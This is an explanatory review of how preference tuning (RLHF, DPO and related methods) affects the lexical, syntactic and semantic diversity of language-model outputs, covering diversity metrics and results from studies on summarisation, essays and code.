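# Does preference tuning narrow a language model's wording, its meaning, or both?

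## Preference tuning and the ways of measuring variety

Preference tuning is a stage of training in which developers adjust a large language model using judgements about which answers are better. Models such as ChatGPT and Claude went through it. After tuning, a model's answers to a repeated prompt often resemble one another more than they did before. Researchers describe this as a loss of output diversity or, in severe cases, as mode collapse. The loss matters to anyone who samples a model repeatedly, for instance to collect story ideas, make training data for another model, or get several attempts at a maths problem in the hope that one succeeds.

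Studies disagree about what goes missing. Answers can grow alike in their wording and grammar, in what they tell the reader, or in both.

### How the training works

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) and generates text by sampling from these probabilities one token at a time. A base model has only been through pretraining, in which it learned to predict the next token across a very large body of text. It can continue almost any text but does not reliably follow instructions.

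Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) usually comes next. Developers train the base model to imitate good answers to a set of prompts. *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) used about 120,000 Reddit posts with summaries for this step.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) adds two further steps. People first compare pairs of answers, and developers use the comparisons to train a reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. For the summaries, the reward model learned from about 64,000 comparisons. The language model then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable. The usual algorithm is proximal policy optimization (PPO), which moves the model in small steps. The quantity to maximize is

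R(x, y) = RM(x, y) − β · KL(π(y|x) ‖ π₀(y|x))

Here x is the prompt, y the answer, RM the reward model's score, π the model in training and π₀ the SFT model it started from. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far π has moved from π₀. The constant β sets how heavily that divergence is penalized; Kirk and colleagues used 0.05.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) needs no separate reward model. It trains the language model directly on pairs of answers, raising the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, with both probabilities measured relative to those under the starting model.

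Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces human judgement with an automatic check, such as whether the final answer is correct or the code passes its tests. It is often used in the same pipeline as preference tuning, but it is a separate method. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, studied Olmo 3, an open family of models whose main versions went through SFT, DPO and RLVR in that order. Comparing only the base model with the finished one therefore measures the combined effect of all three stages.

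### Why seeking reward could concentrate answers

Without the penalty term, the best strategy is to give the highest-scoring answer every time, however many other good answers exist. The penalty is meant to prevent this, and Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025) note in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* that in theory it should preserve some of the base model's variety.

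How much variety the penalty preserves depends on β. Suppose the SFT model gives sixteen different answers to a prompt with equal probability, and the tuned model gives only one of them. The divergence is ln 16, about 2.77, so at β = 0.05 the penalty is 0.14. The narrowing improves the objective if it raises the average reward by more than that. The direction of the divergence also matters. The divergence averages over the answers the tuned model still gives, so an answer that has vanished adds nothing to the sum directly. Karouzos and colleagues describe DPO's objective as "mode-seeking" for the same reason.

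The objective has a known ideal solution:

π*(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) · exp(RM(x, y) / β)

When β is 0.05, an answer that scores 0.1 higher than another has its odds relative to that answer multiplied by e², or about 7.4. Two answers with the same score keep their original odds relative to each other. Whether wording or meaning narrows therefore depends on what the reward model scores higher. A tone or layout that earns higher scores will take over, and the content will converge if a particular opinion or plot earns them.

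Real training only approximates this solution, and its effects can spread from one prompt to another. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025) documents this in reinforcement learning on checkable answers. The number of different answers per question fell below the base model's on average, and it also fell on questions the model had never yet solved, where no answer had earned a reward. SFT can also narrow a model. Karouzos and colleagues point out that when the example answers come from only one or two sources, a model that imitates them faithfully will reproduce their narrow range.

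### Form and content

Tevet and Berant (2020), in *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation*, divide diversity into content (what to say) and form (how to say it). Their first figure shows two sets of five replies, written by crowd workers, to someone who asks what they missed in the first twenty minutes. Set A includes "Pretty much everything", "Nothing, really", and a question about why the person even cares. Set B includes "Not much", "It was pretty dull", and "Very little, it was uneventful". Both sets are diverse in form because the wording varies from reply to reply. Only Set A is diverse in content, since all five replies in Set B mean that nothing important happened.

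Variety in form has two main types. Lexical diversity is variety in words and short word sequences, as in "I feel fine" and "I feel very well". Syntactic diversity is variety in grammatical structure, as in "Someone took it from me" and "It was taken from me". Semantic diversity is variety in content, including a reply's sentiment and its relevance to the question.

Form and content are not independent. Tevet and Berant observe that a writer can easily express one message in many ways, but can hardly change the message without changing the words. The change in words can be tiny, as with a program that returns a + b and one that returns a − b, which differ by one character but compute different things.

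### Measures of form

The simplest measure counts n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words. Distinct-n is the number of different n-grams in a set of outputs divided by the total number of n-grams:

distinct-n = different n-grams / all n-grams

Distinct-n tracks wording, and a high score is no evidence of varied content, as Tevet and Berant confirmed in tests. For example, the film reviews "the film was good", "the film was bad" and "the film was long" contain nine bigrams (two-word sequences) in total. Only five of these are different, because "the film" and "film was" occur three times each, so the score is 5/9, or 0.56. The reviews "I really enjoyed it", "that was great fun" and "what a good film" also contain nine bigrams, but all are different, so the score is 1.00. The second set scores higher even though it repeats one opinion three times, while the first contains two opposite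 verdicts and a remark about length.

Length distorts the ratio as well. The longer a text runs, the more often it reuses words it already contains, so the score drops even when the underlying vocabulary stays the same. Psychologists met this problem decades ago when they used the ratio to study children's speech and found that a child who talked more scored lower. Liu, Sabour and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking and Refining the Distinct Metric*, proposed a correction, expectation-adjusted distinct n-grams (EAD):

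EAD = N / (V · [1 − ((V − 1) / V)^C])

N is the number of different tokens, C the total number of tokens, and V the vocabulary size. The denominator is the expected number of different tokens in C random draws when every token in the vocabulary is equally likely. On replies from ten dialogue methods, EAD had a rank correlation of 0.62 with human ratings of diversity, compared with 0.42 for the plain ratio.

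The correction assumes that all words are equally likely, which is not true of real text, and Liu and colleagues found that EAD still declined with length on text from Twitter. The correction also does little for small sets. With a vocabulary of 30,522 tokens, the expected number of distinct tokens in a text of 100,000 tokens is about 29,370, far below the total. For sixteen answers of fifty tokens each, 800 in all, it is about 790, so EAD is almost the same as the plain ratio. Differences in answer length can therefore still affect the EAD of a handful of answers to one prompt.

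Self-BLEU compares whole outputs with one another. BLEU is a score from machine translation that measures how many of a text's n-grams also occur in a set of reference texts. Zhu and colleagues, who introduced Self-BLEU in *Texygen* (2018), a benchmarking platform for text generators, used the other outputs as the references. *Language Model Evaluation in Open-ended Text Generation* (2021) writes it as

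Self-BLEU(S) = (1 / |S|) · Σ BLEU(s, S without s)

with the sum running over every output s in the set S. A high value means much overlap, so lower is more diverse. The number depends heavily on the length of the n-grams: one model in the *Texygen* results scored 0.916 with BLEU-2, which goes up to two-word sequences, and 0.408 with BLEU-5. Like distinct-n, the score registers shared phrasing and misses shared ideas. The survey *Evaluation of Text Generation* (2020) also cites reports that it can fail to detect mode collapse.

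Self-BLEU is an instance of a general method. Tevet and Berant show that any score of similarity between two texts can be turned into a measure of a set's diversity by averaging the score over every pair in the set and reversing the sign. Most of the measures below use this method and differ only in how they compare two texts.

For grammar, Guo, Shang and Clavel (2024), in *Benchmarking Linguistic Diversity of Large Language Models*, compare parse trees. A parser turns each sentence into a tree whose branches show which word depends on which, and each word gives way to its part of speech. A method known as the Weisfeiler-Lehman graph kernel then compares two trees. It relabels each node according to its own label and its neighbours' labels, repeats this several times, and checks how many of the resulting labels the two trees share. Syntactic diversity is the average distance over all pairs:

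Div(S) = (2 / n(n − 1)) · Σ WL(sᵢ, sⱼ), over all pairs i < j

Because the trees omit the words, "the dog chased the cat" and "the bank raised the rate" have the same tree, and the distance between them is zero. An active sentence and its passive counterpart have different trees even though they describe the same event.

Program code allows a similar comparison. A program's abstract syntax tree shows its structure: loops, conditions, function calls. Shypula and colleagues first replace all variable names with standard ones, so that renaming a variable does not count as variety. They then take the subtrees of height four in two programs and divide the number of different subtrees by the total. Karouzos and colleagues use a related formula on subtrees up to that height:

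D(i, j) = 1 − |Sᵢ ∩ Sⱼ| / |Sᵢ ∪ Sⱼ|

where Sᵢ is the collection of subtrees in program i. They apply it only to programs that pass their tests. Program-tree distance separates a loop from a recursive function even when both return the same results, and it treats a changed operator as a small difference even when the results have nothing in common.

### Measures of content

Most studies measure meaning with embeddings. An embedding model such as Sentence-BERT (SBERT) converts a text into a list of numbers, or vector, in such a way that texts with similar meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. For K outputs with vectors e₁ to e_K, embedding distance is

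D = 1 − (2 / K(K − 1)) · Σ cos(eᵢ, eⱼ), over all pairs i < j

A value near 0 means the outputs are nearly interchangeable by this standard, and a value near 1 means they have little in common. Guo and colleagues halve the distance to fit a scale from 0 to 1, so their numbers are not directly comparable with those from studies that do not halve it.

An embedding compresses topic, tone and claim into one vector. "The film was good" and "the film was bad" can therefore have similar vectors, because they share a topic and most of their words. Incoherent outputs lie far apart, which raises the diversity score. In one comparison by Shypula and colleagues, a base model appeared the most diverse by embedding distance, though very few of its programs were valid. They also point out that developers train and test embedding models mostly on human writing, so it is unclear how well the vectors represent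 the output of very different language models.

Natural language inference (NLI) can detect contradictions that embeddings can miss. An NLI classifier takes two sentences and predicts whether the first entails the second, contradicts it, or does neither (neutral). In *Semantic Diversity in Dialogue with Natural Language Inference*, Stasaski and Hearst (2022) run the classifier on every pair of replies in both orders, adding 1 for each contradiction, subtracting 1 for each entailment and counting each neutral pair as 0. In their example, three replies give six ordered pairs, of which two are contradictions, three are neutral and one is an entailment, so NLI diversity is 2 − 1 = 1. A refined version adds or subtracts the classifier's probability for its predicted label instead of 1.

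Karouzos and colleagues put the measure on a different scale:

D = 1 − mean of [P(entailment) − P(contradiction)]

with the mean taken over pairs in both orders. Here 0 stands for outputs that all entail one another, 1 for outputs that are neutral, and anything above 1 for a surplus of contradictions. In both versions disagreement counts for more than difference. Two stories about unrelated events are merely neutral, while a model that muddles its facts from one answer to the next gets a high score. Long answers are a further difficulty, since the classifiers learned from single sentences. Kirk and colleagues feed the classifier sentences drawn from each output, while Karouzos and colleagues match sentences by position, the first with the first and so on. Either way, two answers that make the same points in a different order may look less alike than they are.

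The Vendi Score answers a more intuitive question: how many really different outputs does the set contain? Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, borrowed the idea from ecology, where an "effective number" of species takes account of how evenly a population divides among them. The calculation starts from a table of similarities between all n outputs, with 1 for identical and 0 for wholly dissimilar. Dividing the table by n gives a matrix whose eigenvalues λ₁ to λₙ are never negative and add up to 1, like a set of probabilities. The score is the exponential of their entropy:

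VS = exp(−Σ λᵢ log λᵢ)

Four identical outputs have a Vendi Score of 1, and four wholly dissimilar ones have a score of 4. If the four outputs form two pairs, identical within each pair and wholly dissimilar between them, the eigenvalues are ½, ½, 0 and 0, and the score is 2. If three outputs are identical and the fourth is wholly dissimilar, the eigenvalues are ¾, ¼, 0 and 0, and the score is 1.75. *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (2026) places the score in a family of measures, most of which can be read as an effective number of distinct items. Average distance cannot be read this way. In a large sample, it rises from 0.5 for two equal groups to 0.75 for four and 0.875 for eight, while the Vendi Score rises from 2 to 4 to 8.

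The Vendi Score can be no better than the similarities used to compute it. Karouzos and colleagues take those similarities from SBERT, so their score shares SBERT's errors, and they acknowledge that agreement between the two is not independent confirmation. The score also doesn't account for quality, and Friedman and Dieng advise using it alongside a separate quality measure.

Another language model can act as the judge. For stories, Shypula and colleagues asked a GPT-4.1 mini model to rate how far two stories overlap in concept and theme, on 32 sampled pairs per prompt. Unlike an n-gram count, a model judge can in principle recognize that two stories share a plot even when their sentences differ. But its ratings may be unreliable. Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026), in *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, collected ratings of 100 human-written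 and 100 AI-written stories without telling the raters which was which. People rated the two groups almost equally for creativity, at 3.16 and 3.27 out of 5. The model judge gave every AI-written story a perfect 5 for creativity and for five other qualities, so its scores did not distinguish between AI-written stories. Because the study covered ratings of single stories rather than of the similarity between two, it bears most on effective semantic diversity, which counts only outputs that pass a quality test, when a model judge decides which outputs pass.

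Researchers can measure variety in meaning without a judge when the outputs are programs. Shypula and colleagues run each program on a fixed set of test inputs and treat two programs as having the same meaning if all their results match. This method may undercount variety in meaning because the tests can omit a rare input on which two programs differ, but differences in variable names or layout can't inflate the count.

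A high score on any of these measures also doesn't indicate good writing. Tutone and colleagues applied EAD and embedding distance within single stories and found almost no relation between either measure and how creative human readers found the stories.

### One prompt or many

The same formula can give opposite results depending on which outputs go into the set. Kirk and colleagues define two cases for any diversity measure D. They sampled sixteen outputs for each of 500 prompts. Per-input diversity applies D to the outputs for one prompt at a time and averages the results over the N prompts:

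per-input diversity = (1 / N) · Σ D(outputs for prompt i)

Across-input diversity takes a single output from each prompt, pools them and applies D once:

across-input diversity = D(first output for prompt 1, …, first output for prompt N)

A model that gives one fixed, fitting answer to each question has the lowest possible per-input diversity, but its across-input diversity may be high because the questions differ. A model that picks at random from sixteen stock replies, whatever the question, would look varied on any one prompt but monotonous over 500. *Measuring and Improving Semantic Diversity of Dialogue Generation* (2022) likewise points out that a dialogue system's varied replies to each test item do not guarantee variety across the whole test set. Someone who asks one model for ten story ideas will notice a lack of per-input diversity. Guo and colleagues chose to measure across-input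 diversity because they were interested in general habits of language over many texts.

### Four possible patterns

Form and content can each shrink or hold up, which gives four possible outcomes. Studies report all four.

- **Both fall.** Kirk and colleagues found less variety in wording and in meaning after RLHF than after SFT when they sampled several summaries of the same post.
- **Form falls alone.** In code, Shypula and colleagues found that preference-tuned models used fewer different word sequences and program structures than SFT models, while effective semantic diversity rose.
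- **Meaning falls alone.** Karouzos and colleagues compared base models with the end products of SFT, DPO and RLVR. Embedding distance dropped sharply, while EAD stayed level or increased.
- **Neither falls.** In creative writing, Shypula and colleagues found that preference-tuned models scored higher than SFT models on both EAD and effective semantic diversity. The model judge's similarity ratings, taken without regard to quality, pointed the other way: the stories had grown more alike in concept and theme.

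## The view that wording and meaning narrow together

The simplest account of the loss of variety is that preference tuning leaves a model with fewer different answers to give, so both its wording and its meaning vary less. The evidence comes from studies that measured both kinds of variety in the same outputs and found that both fell.

### Repeated summaries of one text

Early reports of reduced variety after RLHF relied on Self-BLEU, which measures only shared phrasing. Kirk and colleagues added measures of content. They trained Meta's LLaMA 7B to summarize Reddit posts, once with SFT alone and once with SFT followed by PPO. They scored the sixteen summaries of each post with EAD (averaged over sequences of one to five words), embedding distance and NLI diversity. EAD and embedding distance were both much lower after RLHF, while NLI diversity showed no meaningful difference. RLHF also improved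 quality as judged by GPT-4, which preferred the RLHF model's summaries to the human-written ones more often than it preferred the SFT model's.

Exact figures are available for a parallel experiment with five sizes of OPT, an older family of Meta models. In the largest model, with 6.7 billion parameters, EAD fell from 0.79 after SFT to 0.07 after RLHF, and embedding distance fell from 0.45 to 0.06. NLI diversity fell from 0.06 to −1.54, which means that entailments between the summaries far outweighed contradictions after RLHF. The pattern was much the same in the smallest model, with 125 million parameters, where EAD fell from 0.81 to 0.15 and embedding distance from 0.50 to 0.15.

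A score of 0.07 is close to the lowest possible. Sixteen identical summaries, each free of internal repetition, would have a distinct-n of 1/16, or about 0.06, and EAD is almost the same as distinct-n for a set this small. The largest OPT model was therefore writing nearly the same summary sixteen times. Its wording and meaning had narrowed together, but near-copies score low on any measure of diversity, so the agreement between the measures adds little evidence here.

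In *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) repeated the measurements on a newer model, Llama-3.1-8B, and got less extreme results. They again used sixteen summaries for each of 500 texts. They trained the model on Reddit posts and tested it on news articles from CNN and the *Daily Mail*, using PPO, DPO and three other training methods. KTO uses single answers labelled desirable or undesirable. ORPO adds a preference term to ordinary imitation of the preferred answer. GRPO resembles PPO but compares each answer's reward with the average for a group of answers to the same prompt.

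| Training, all on Reddit data | EAD | Embedding distance | NLI diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 0.86 | 0.46 | 1.08 |
| SFT, then PPO | 0.63 | 0.21 | 1.07 |
| SFT, then GRPO | 0.68 | 0.35 | 1.08 |
| SFT, then DPO | 0.75 | 0.24 | 0.95 |
| SFT, then KTO | 0.76 | 0.41 | 1.07 |
| SFT, then ORPO | 0.76 | 0.32 | 1.01 |

All five methods lowered both EAD and embedding distance, but not in proportion. DPO and KTO ended with almost the same EAD, yet DPO cut embedding distance by about half from the SFT model's level and KTO by only about a tenth.

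NLI diversity hardly changed except under DPO, but this is weak evidence that the summaries stayed diverse in content. A score near 1 means that most sentence pairs are neutral, and two sentences from different summaries of one article are often neutral because they concern different facts, even when the summaries as a whole make the same points.

The joint fall also depended on the SFT data. When SFT used news articles, the model started lower, at 0.77 for EAD and 0.30 for embedding distance, and preference tuning on Reddit data then left both almost unchanged. DPO ended at the same two values. DPO also had little effect on quality. The share of news summaries that a model judge preferred to the human-written ones rose only from 54.9% to 56.8%, whereas it rose from 36.1% to 58.1% when SFT had used Reddit posts. Variety may have changed little because the tuning barely changed how the model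 handled news.

Even within summarization, EAD can fall without a change in embedding distance. After SFT on a mixture of Reddit and news data, KTO and ORPO each lowered EAD from 0.87 to 0.77, while embedding distance stayed at 0.31.

### Summaries of different texts

A broader version of the view holds that a tuned model falls back on the same style or subject whatever the prompt. Kirk and colleagues tested this by pooling one summary per post to measure across-input diversity. They found a much smaller effect, with LLaMA only slightly less diverse after RLHF than after SFT.

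They also tried best-of-16 sampling, in which the SFT model writes sixteen summaries and the one the reward model scores highest is kept. The chosen summaries were at least about as varied across posts as ordinary SFT outputs, measured by EAD and embedding distance. The reward model's scoring therefore can't fully explain the drop after RLHF, and some of it must come from how PPO trains the model.

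Among the OPT models, the gap in across-input diversity between RLHF and SFT closed as model size increased. At 125 million parameters, embedding distance was 0.63 after RLHF and 0.73 after SFT. At 6.7 billion, it was 0.73 for both, and EAD was also equal at 0.87. So the 6.7-billion-parameter RLHF model still wrote different summaries for different posts, even though it wrote nearly the same summary each time it was given the same post.

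The domain-shift experiments include a clearer example of sameness across texts. Karouzos and colleagues had a larger model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, summarize the news articles, and used its summaries as the preferred answers in both SFT and preference tuning. The resulting DPO model used the same format to summarize articles about food trends, a Greek island and football technology. It wrote that the article "discusses" something, and then that the author "argues" or "describes" something. About 10% of its summaries followed this format, compared with 10.5% of the larger model's and about 0.2% of the human-written ones.

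The model's summaries of any one article were also very alike in both wording (EAD of 0.52) and meaning (embedding distance of 0.07). But SFT on the larger model's summaries had brought the scores down to 0.51 and 0.07 before any preference tuning. PPO after the same SFT gave more varied summaries, at 0.62 and 0.22. Imitating a single source, rather than preference tuning, caused wording and meaning to narrow together here.

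### Answers to open-ended prompts

Khoriaty, Williams-King and Feng (2026), in *I've Seen How This Goes*, measure variety by testing how well a language model can predict one answer when given the others, rather than by counting words or comparing embeddings. If the answers share a phrase, a layout or a plot, the earlier ones make the next one easier to predict.

A separate base model, Qwen2.5-3B, reads the prompt p followed by the answers r₁ to rₙ in one sequence. The surprise at answer k, in bits per byte of text, is

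aₖ = −log₂ θ(rₖ | p, r₁, …, rₖ₋₁) / ‖rₖ‖

where θ is the probability that the base model assigns and ‖rₖ‖ is the answer's length in bytes. The calculation runs over many random orderings of the answers and averages the results. The last value, aₙ, is the surprise that remains once the model has read all the other answers.

Random characters would stay surprising however many the model read, so the method also computes a coherence term from each answer read on its own:

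C = 2^(−h)

Here h is the average surprise per byte of the single answers. The final score is D = C · aₙ.

In a trial on sets of ten texts, paraphrases of one text had a coherence of 0.58 and a remaining surprise of 0.16, for a score of 0.09. Sets that mixed formats such as recipes, poems and code had almost the same coherence but a remaining surprise of 0.31, and scored 0.19. Random characters had a remaining surprise of 6.68, but their coherence of 0.007 brought the score down to 0.05. The correction for incoherence is imperfect, though, because sets with scrambled words inside several templates scored 0.29, higher than the coherent mixed-format sets. This could inflate the scores of base models, whose answers are more often incoherent.

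Khoriaty and colleagues applied the measure to OLMo-2-7B, an open model with a published version from each stage of training. They sampled ten answers per prompt and cut all answers to a prompt to the same length. Their prompts came from AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions, and from NoveltyBench, a benchmark made to test variety.

| Stage | AlpacaEval (150 prompts) | NoveltyBench (39 prompts) |
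|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.481 | 0.481 |
| After SFT | 0.329 | 0.369 |
| After DPO | 0.286 | 0.312 |
| After RLVR | 0.281 | 0.303 |

The score fell at every stage, but SFT accounts for about three quarters of the total fall on AlpacaEval and DPO for about a fifth. The paper counts the drop from SFT to DPO as statistically significant, although its table gives a p-value of 1.0 for that step on AlpacaEval. That p-value looks like a misprint, because the average drop was 0.68 times the standard deviation of the differences between prompts, which is very unlikely to happen by chance over 150 prompts.

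Across prompts and stages, the surprise score rose and fell with both EAD and embedding distance. Khoriaty and colleagues conclude that all three measure the same loss of diversity. But the comparison pools all four stages, so the large gap between the base model and the rest could produce much of the correlation. It is therefore unclear how closely the measures agree on the smaller step from SFT to DPO.

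The surprise score cannot show how much of the loss is in wording and how much is in meaning, since it responds to any pattern that helps prediction. It is still sensitive to some differences in content that word counts miss. Tevet and Berant's benchmark includes a subset in which distinct-n has no correlation with whether the answers differ in content. On the subset's three tasks, the surprise score had rank correlations of 0.64, 0.35 and 0.32 with that label, while embedding distance reached 0.73, 0.53 and 0.63. Some of the surprise score's correlation is an artifact of the data, because the sets of paraphrases tend to repeat odd, dramatic endings that lower their coherence. Without the coherence term, the correlations were 0.49, 0.23 and 0.12.

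### Essays by different writers

If a model's suggestions narrow, what people write with its help could narrow too. Padmakumar and He (2023), in *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?*, tested this with 38 paid writers, who produced 300 short argumentative essays on ten topics. In each session, a writer wrote three essays on different topics, one without a model's help, one with suggestions from GPT-3 (a base model), and one with suggestions from InstructGPT (a version tuned on human feedback). With either model, the writer could press a key to see five possible continuations, then accept, edit or ignore them.

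For wording, Padmakumar and He calculated the share of distinct n-grams across all the essays from each condition. For content, they had GPT-3.5 reduce each essay to a list of key points, about seven on average, and grouped similar points into clusters. The number of clusters divided by the number of points gives the share of distinct points. They judged similarity with Rouge-L, which measures word overlap, and with BERTScore, which uses embeddings. The result depends on how similar two points must be to count as the same, so they tried four thresholds for each method. The table gives results for one threshold per method.

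| Share that is distinct | No model | GPT-3 | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single words | 0.119 | 0.116 | 0.115 |
| Five-word sequences | 0.991 | 0.988 | 0.977 |
| Key points, by Rouge-L | 0.941 | 0.927 | 0.877 |
| Key points, by BERTScore | 0.805 | 0.787 | 0.730 |

Essays written with InstructGPT had a significantly smaller share of distinct key points than essays written with GPT-3 or without a model, at all eight thresholds. GPT-3 had no significant effect. The differences in wording were small but in the same direction. The repeated phrases help explain why wording and content narrowed together. In the InstructGPT essays, they often contained the substance of an argument, such as "to focus on animal welfare", whereas essays written without a model more often repeated stock phrases such as "but on the other hand".

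The sameness came from the model's text, since the parts that people typed themselves were no more repetitive than essays written without a model. Writers accepted about 70% of suggestions from either model, and each model supplied roughly a third of the characters in the finished essays. But InstructGPT's five suggestions were more alike, with an average Rouge-L similarity of 0.20, compared with 0.11 for GPT-3. The sampling settings favoured varied text and discouraged repeated words, so cautious sampling can't explain the result.

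The experiment compares a base model with InstructGPT, whose training included SFT as well as preference tuning, so it cannot show which stage made the suggestions more alike. The measure of content also depends on how GPT-3.5 summarizes the essays. If GPT-3.5 tends to phrase different arguments alike, that would lower the count of distinct points.

### What joint falls imply

The usual inference from these results is that the whole distribution of outputs has contracted. Probability that once spread over many answers now sits on a few, so everything that used to vary from answer to answer varies less. Padmakumar and He link their findings to earlier reports that tuning on human feedback lowers the entropy of a model's outputs. Entropy, written H, measures in bits how widely probability is spread. If each answer has one definite meaning, its entropy divides into two parts:

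H(answer) = H(meaning) + H(wording given the meaning)

Suppose an SFT model can express four meanings in four ways each, all equally likely. Its entropy is 4 bits, 2 from meaning and 2 from wording. A tuned model with two meanings and two wordings for each has 2 bits, 1 from each source, so it has narrowed in both. A model that keeps all four wordings of a single meaning also has 2 bits, but they all come from wording. Lower total entropy alone therefore doesn't show that both parts fell. A fall in both EAD and embedding distance doesn't show this either, because each measure responds to both wording and content, so some agreement between them is expected.

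The cause of the contraction is also uncertain. Kirk and colleagues tried penalties for moving away from the SFT model, with weights from 0.01 to 1.0, and found that heavier penalties lowered per-input diversity and generally quality as well. If the pursuit of reward concentrates the answers, heavier penalties should instead preserve more variety. They did not identify the reason for the result. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* reports a controlled comparison in which SFT and reward-based training had different effects on the variety of next-token predictions and on the variety of complete outputs, so "contraction" may cover more than one process.

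The cleanest comparisons of SFT with preference tuning come from summaries by open models of at most eight billion parameters. The source text fixes most of what a good summary can say, so results may differ on tasks with freer content. Kirk and colleagues also ran initial tests on models trained to follow general instructions and saw no meaningful differences in diversity between SFT and RLHF. They suspected that the measures suit short outputs and that the RLHF models' longer answers distorted the comparison. Another possible explanation is that the SFT model may have learned narrow habits before preference tuning, because its example answers came from text-davinci-003, the tuned model that Padmakumar and He used as InstructGPT.

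## The view that form narrows while usable content survives

Variety in meaning might hold up better on tasks that leave the content more open than summarization does. Losing variety might also matter less if the lost answers were bad ones. Shypula and colleagues found that form narrowed in code while effective semantic diversity rose. Their results are relevant to both ideas because their programming tasks have no correct answer, and only programs that run count toward variety in meaning.

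### Programs with no set purpose

The tasks started as problems from CodeNet, a collection of competitive programming exercises. Shypula and colleagues had a language model rewrite more than 300 of them to keep the description of the input but remove the purpose. They then selected 108 by hand and corrected the model's mistakes. Each prompt describes the input, gives an example and names a function to write. In one, the function receives sets of four real numbers. The first two numbers in the example, 35.68 and 139.77, are the latitude and longitude of Tokyo, but the prompt doesn't mention geography. A model could add the numbers, sort them or calculate a distance, and any of these would be acceptable.

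Each model wrote 3,456 programs, 32 per task, under each of three prompt styles. One style contained only the task, another put two worked examples before it, and the last also included an instruction to describe the function before writing it. Every program ran on at least ten test inputs. A program is valid if it returns a result for every input without an error, and valid programs with matching results count as having the same meaning.

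Validity is a weak test of usefulness, since a function that ignores its input and always returns 0 passes. The comparison also includes the data type of each result, so two programs count as having different meanings if one returns some numbers as a list and the other returns the same numbers as a tuple (a different kind of Python sequence). Shypula and colleagues also ran a stricter version of the experiment that accepted only lists of fewer than 1,000 whole numbers, which rules out such differences, and the main results held.

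### How the score combines quality and variety

The simpler of two formulas for effective semantic diversity is a share:

unique-valid share = different meanings among the valid outputs / K

where K is the number of outputs sampled. This equals the fraction of outputs that are valid, multiplied by the number of different meanings per valid output. A model can therefore raise its score by making fewer mistakes or by repeating itself less.

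The other formula compares outputs in pairs:

pairwise score = (2 / K(K − 1)) · Σ d(i, j), over all pairs i < j

The distance d is 0 if both outputs are invalid, or if both are valid and have the same meaning. Otherwise it is 1.

Suppose a base model and a tuned model each write ten programs for the same task. Three of the base model's programs are valid, and each does something different. Nine of the tuned model's programs are valid, but four do one thing, three do another, and the last two each do something different from all the rest.

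| | Base model | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Valid programs | 3 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Sizes of groups with the same meaning | 1, 1, 1 | 4, 3, 1, 1 |
| Unique-valid share | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Pairwise score | 0.53 | 0.80 |
| Pairwise score among valid programs only | 1.00 | 0.75 |

Ten programs form 45 pairs. For the base model, 3 pairs contain two valid programs with different meanings and 21 pair a valid program with an invalid one, so the pairwise score is 24/45. For the tuned model, 27 of the 36 pairs of valid programs differ in meaning and another 9 pair a valid program with an invalid one, so the score is 36/45. Both overall scores rise after tuning even though the valid programs become more alike.

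The measure treats a working program and a broken one as different in meaning, which is odd for a measure of usable variety. These mixed pairs supply 21 of the base model's 24 points. A model that wrote five working programs with the same meaning and five broken ones would score 25/45, or 0.56, more than the base model, which wrote three working programs with different meanings. In an appendix, Shypula and colleagues give a version in which a pair scores 1 only if both outputs are valid and their meanings differ. On that version, the base model scores 0.07 and the tuned model 0.60.

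The oddity does not affect the main results for code, which use the unique-valid share. Shypula and colleagues kept the pairwise formula for comparisons among valid programs, where mixed pairs cannot occur. They needed it because models differ in how many valid programs they write, and the unique-valid share drops as that number grows. A model that can write only four different programs would score 4/9 on nine valid programs and 4/90 on ninety. The fraction of pairs that differ instead settles near a fixed value as the number of programs grows.

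Nobody can run a story, so for creative writing the GPT-4.1 mini judge rated quality as well as similarity, using six criteria that included plot logic and originality. One version of the score multiplies the results, each on a scale from 0 to 1:

pair score = difference between the stories × quality of one × quality of the other

Quality weighs heavily in this score because it is counted once for each story. If both stories' quality rises from 0.6 to 0.8, the score goes up from 0.18 to 0.19 even if the difference between them drops from 0.5 to 0.3. Creative writing scores higher after preference tuning, but the stories may still have grown more alike.

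### Results when every program counts

The SFT models came from Tulu 2 and Tulu 3, open families that the Allen Institute for AI built on Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3.1. Shypula and colleagues compared models of the same family and size under the same prompt style. They report Cohen's d, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores, and call values beyond 0.8 large. In the table, a positive number means the later training stage scored higher, and an asterisk marks a p-value below 0.05. EAD on four-word sequences measures lexical diversity, and the embeddings come from CodeBERTScore, a model trained on code.

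| Comparison | Validity | Effective semantic diversity | Syntactic diversity | Lexical diversity | Embedding distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base to SFT | +1.37* | +1.36* | −0.34 | +0.21 | −0.42 |
| SFT to DPO | +0.51 | +0.39 | −0.90* | −0.63* | −1.52* |
| SFT to RL | +3.19* | +2.49* | −2.43* | −1.20* | −2.29* |
| DPO to RL | +0.10 | −0.14 | −0.60* | −0.78* | −0.01 |

The pattern is clearest in the step from SFT to reinforcement learning (RL), where validity and effective semantic diversity rose a great deal while syntactic and lexical diversity fell. The effect sizes compare each change with the spread of scores across models and prompt styles, so an effect of +2.49 doesn't mean that the number of different programs more than doubled. With the stricter rule about lists of whole numbers, the effects were +3.14 for effective semantic diversity, −2.18 for syntactic diversity and −1.04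 for lexical diversity.

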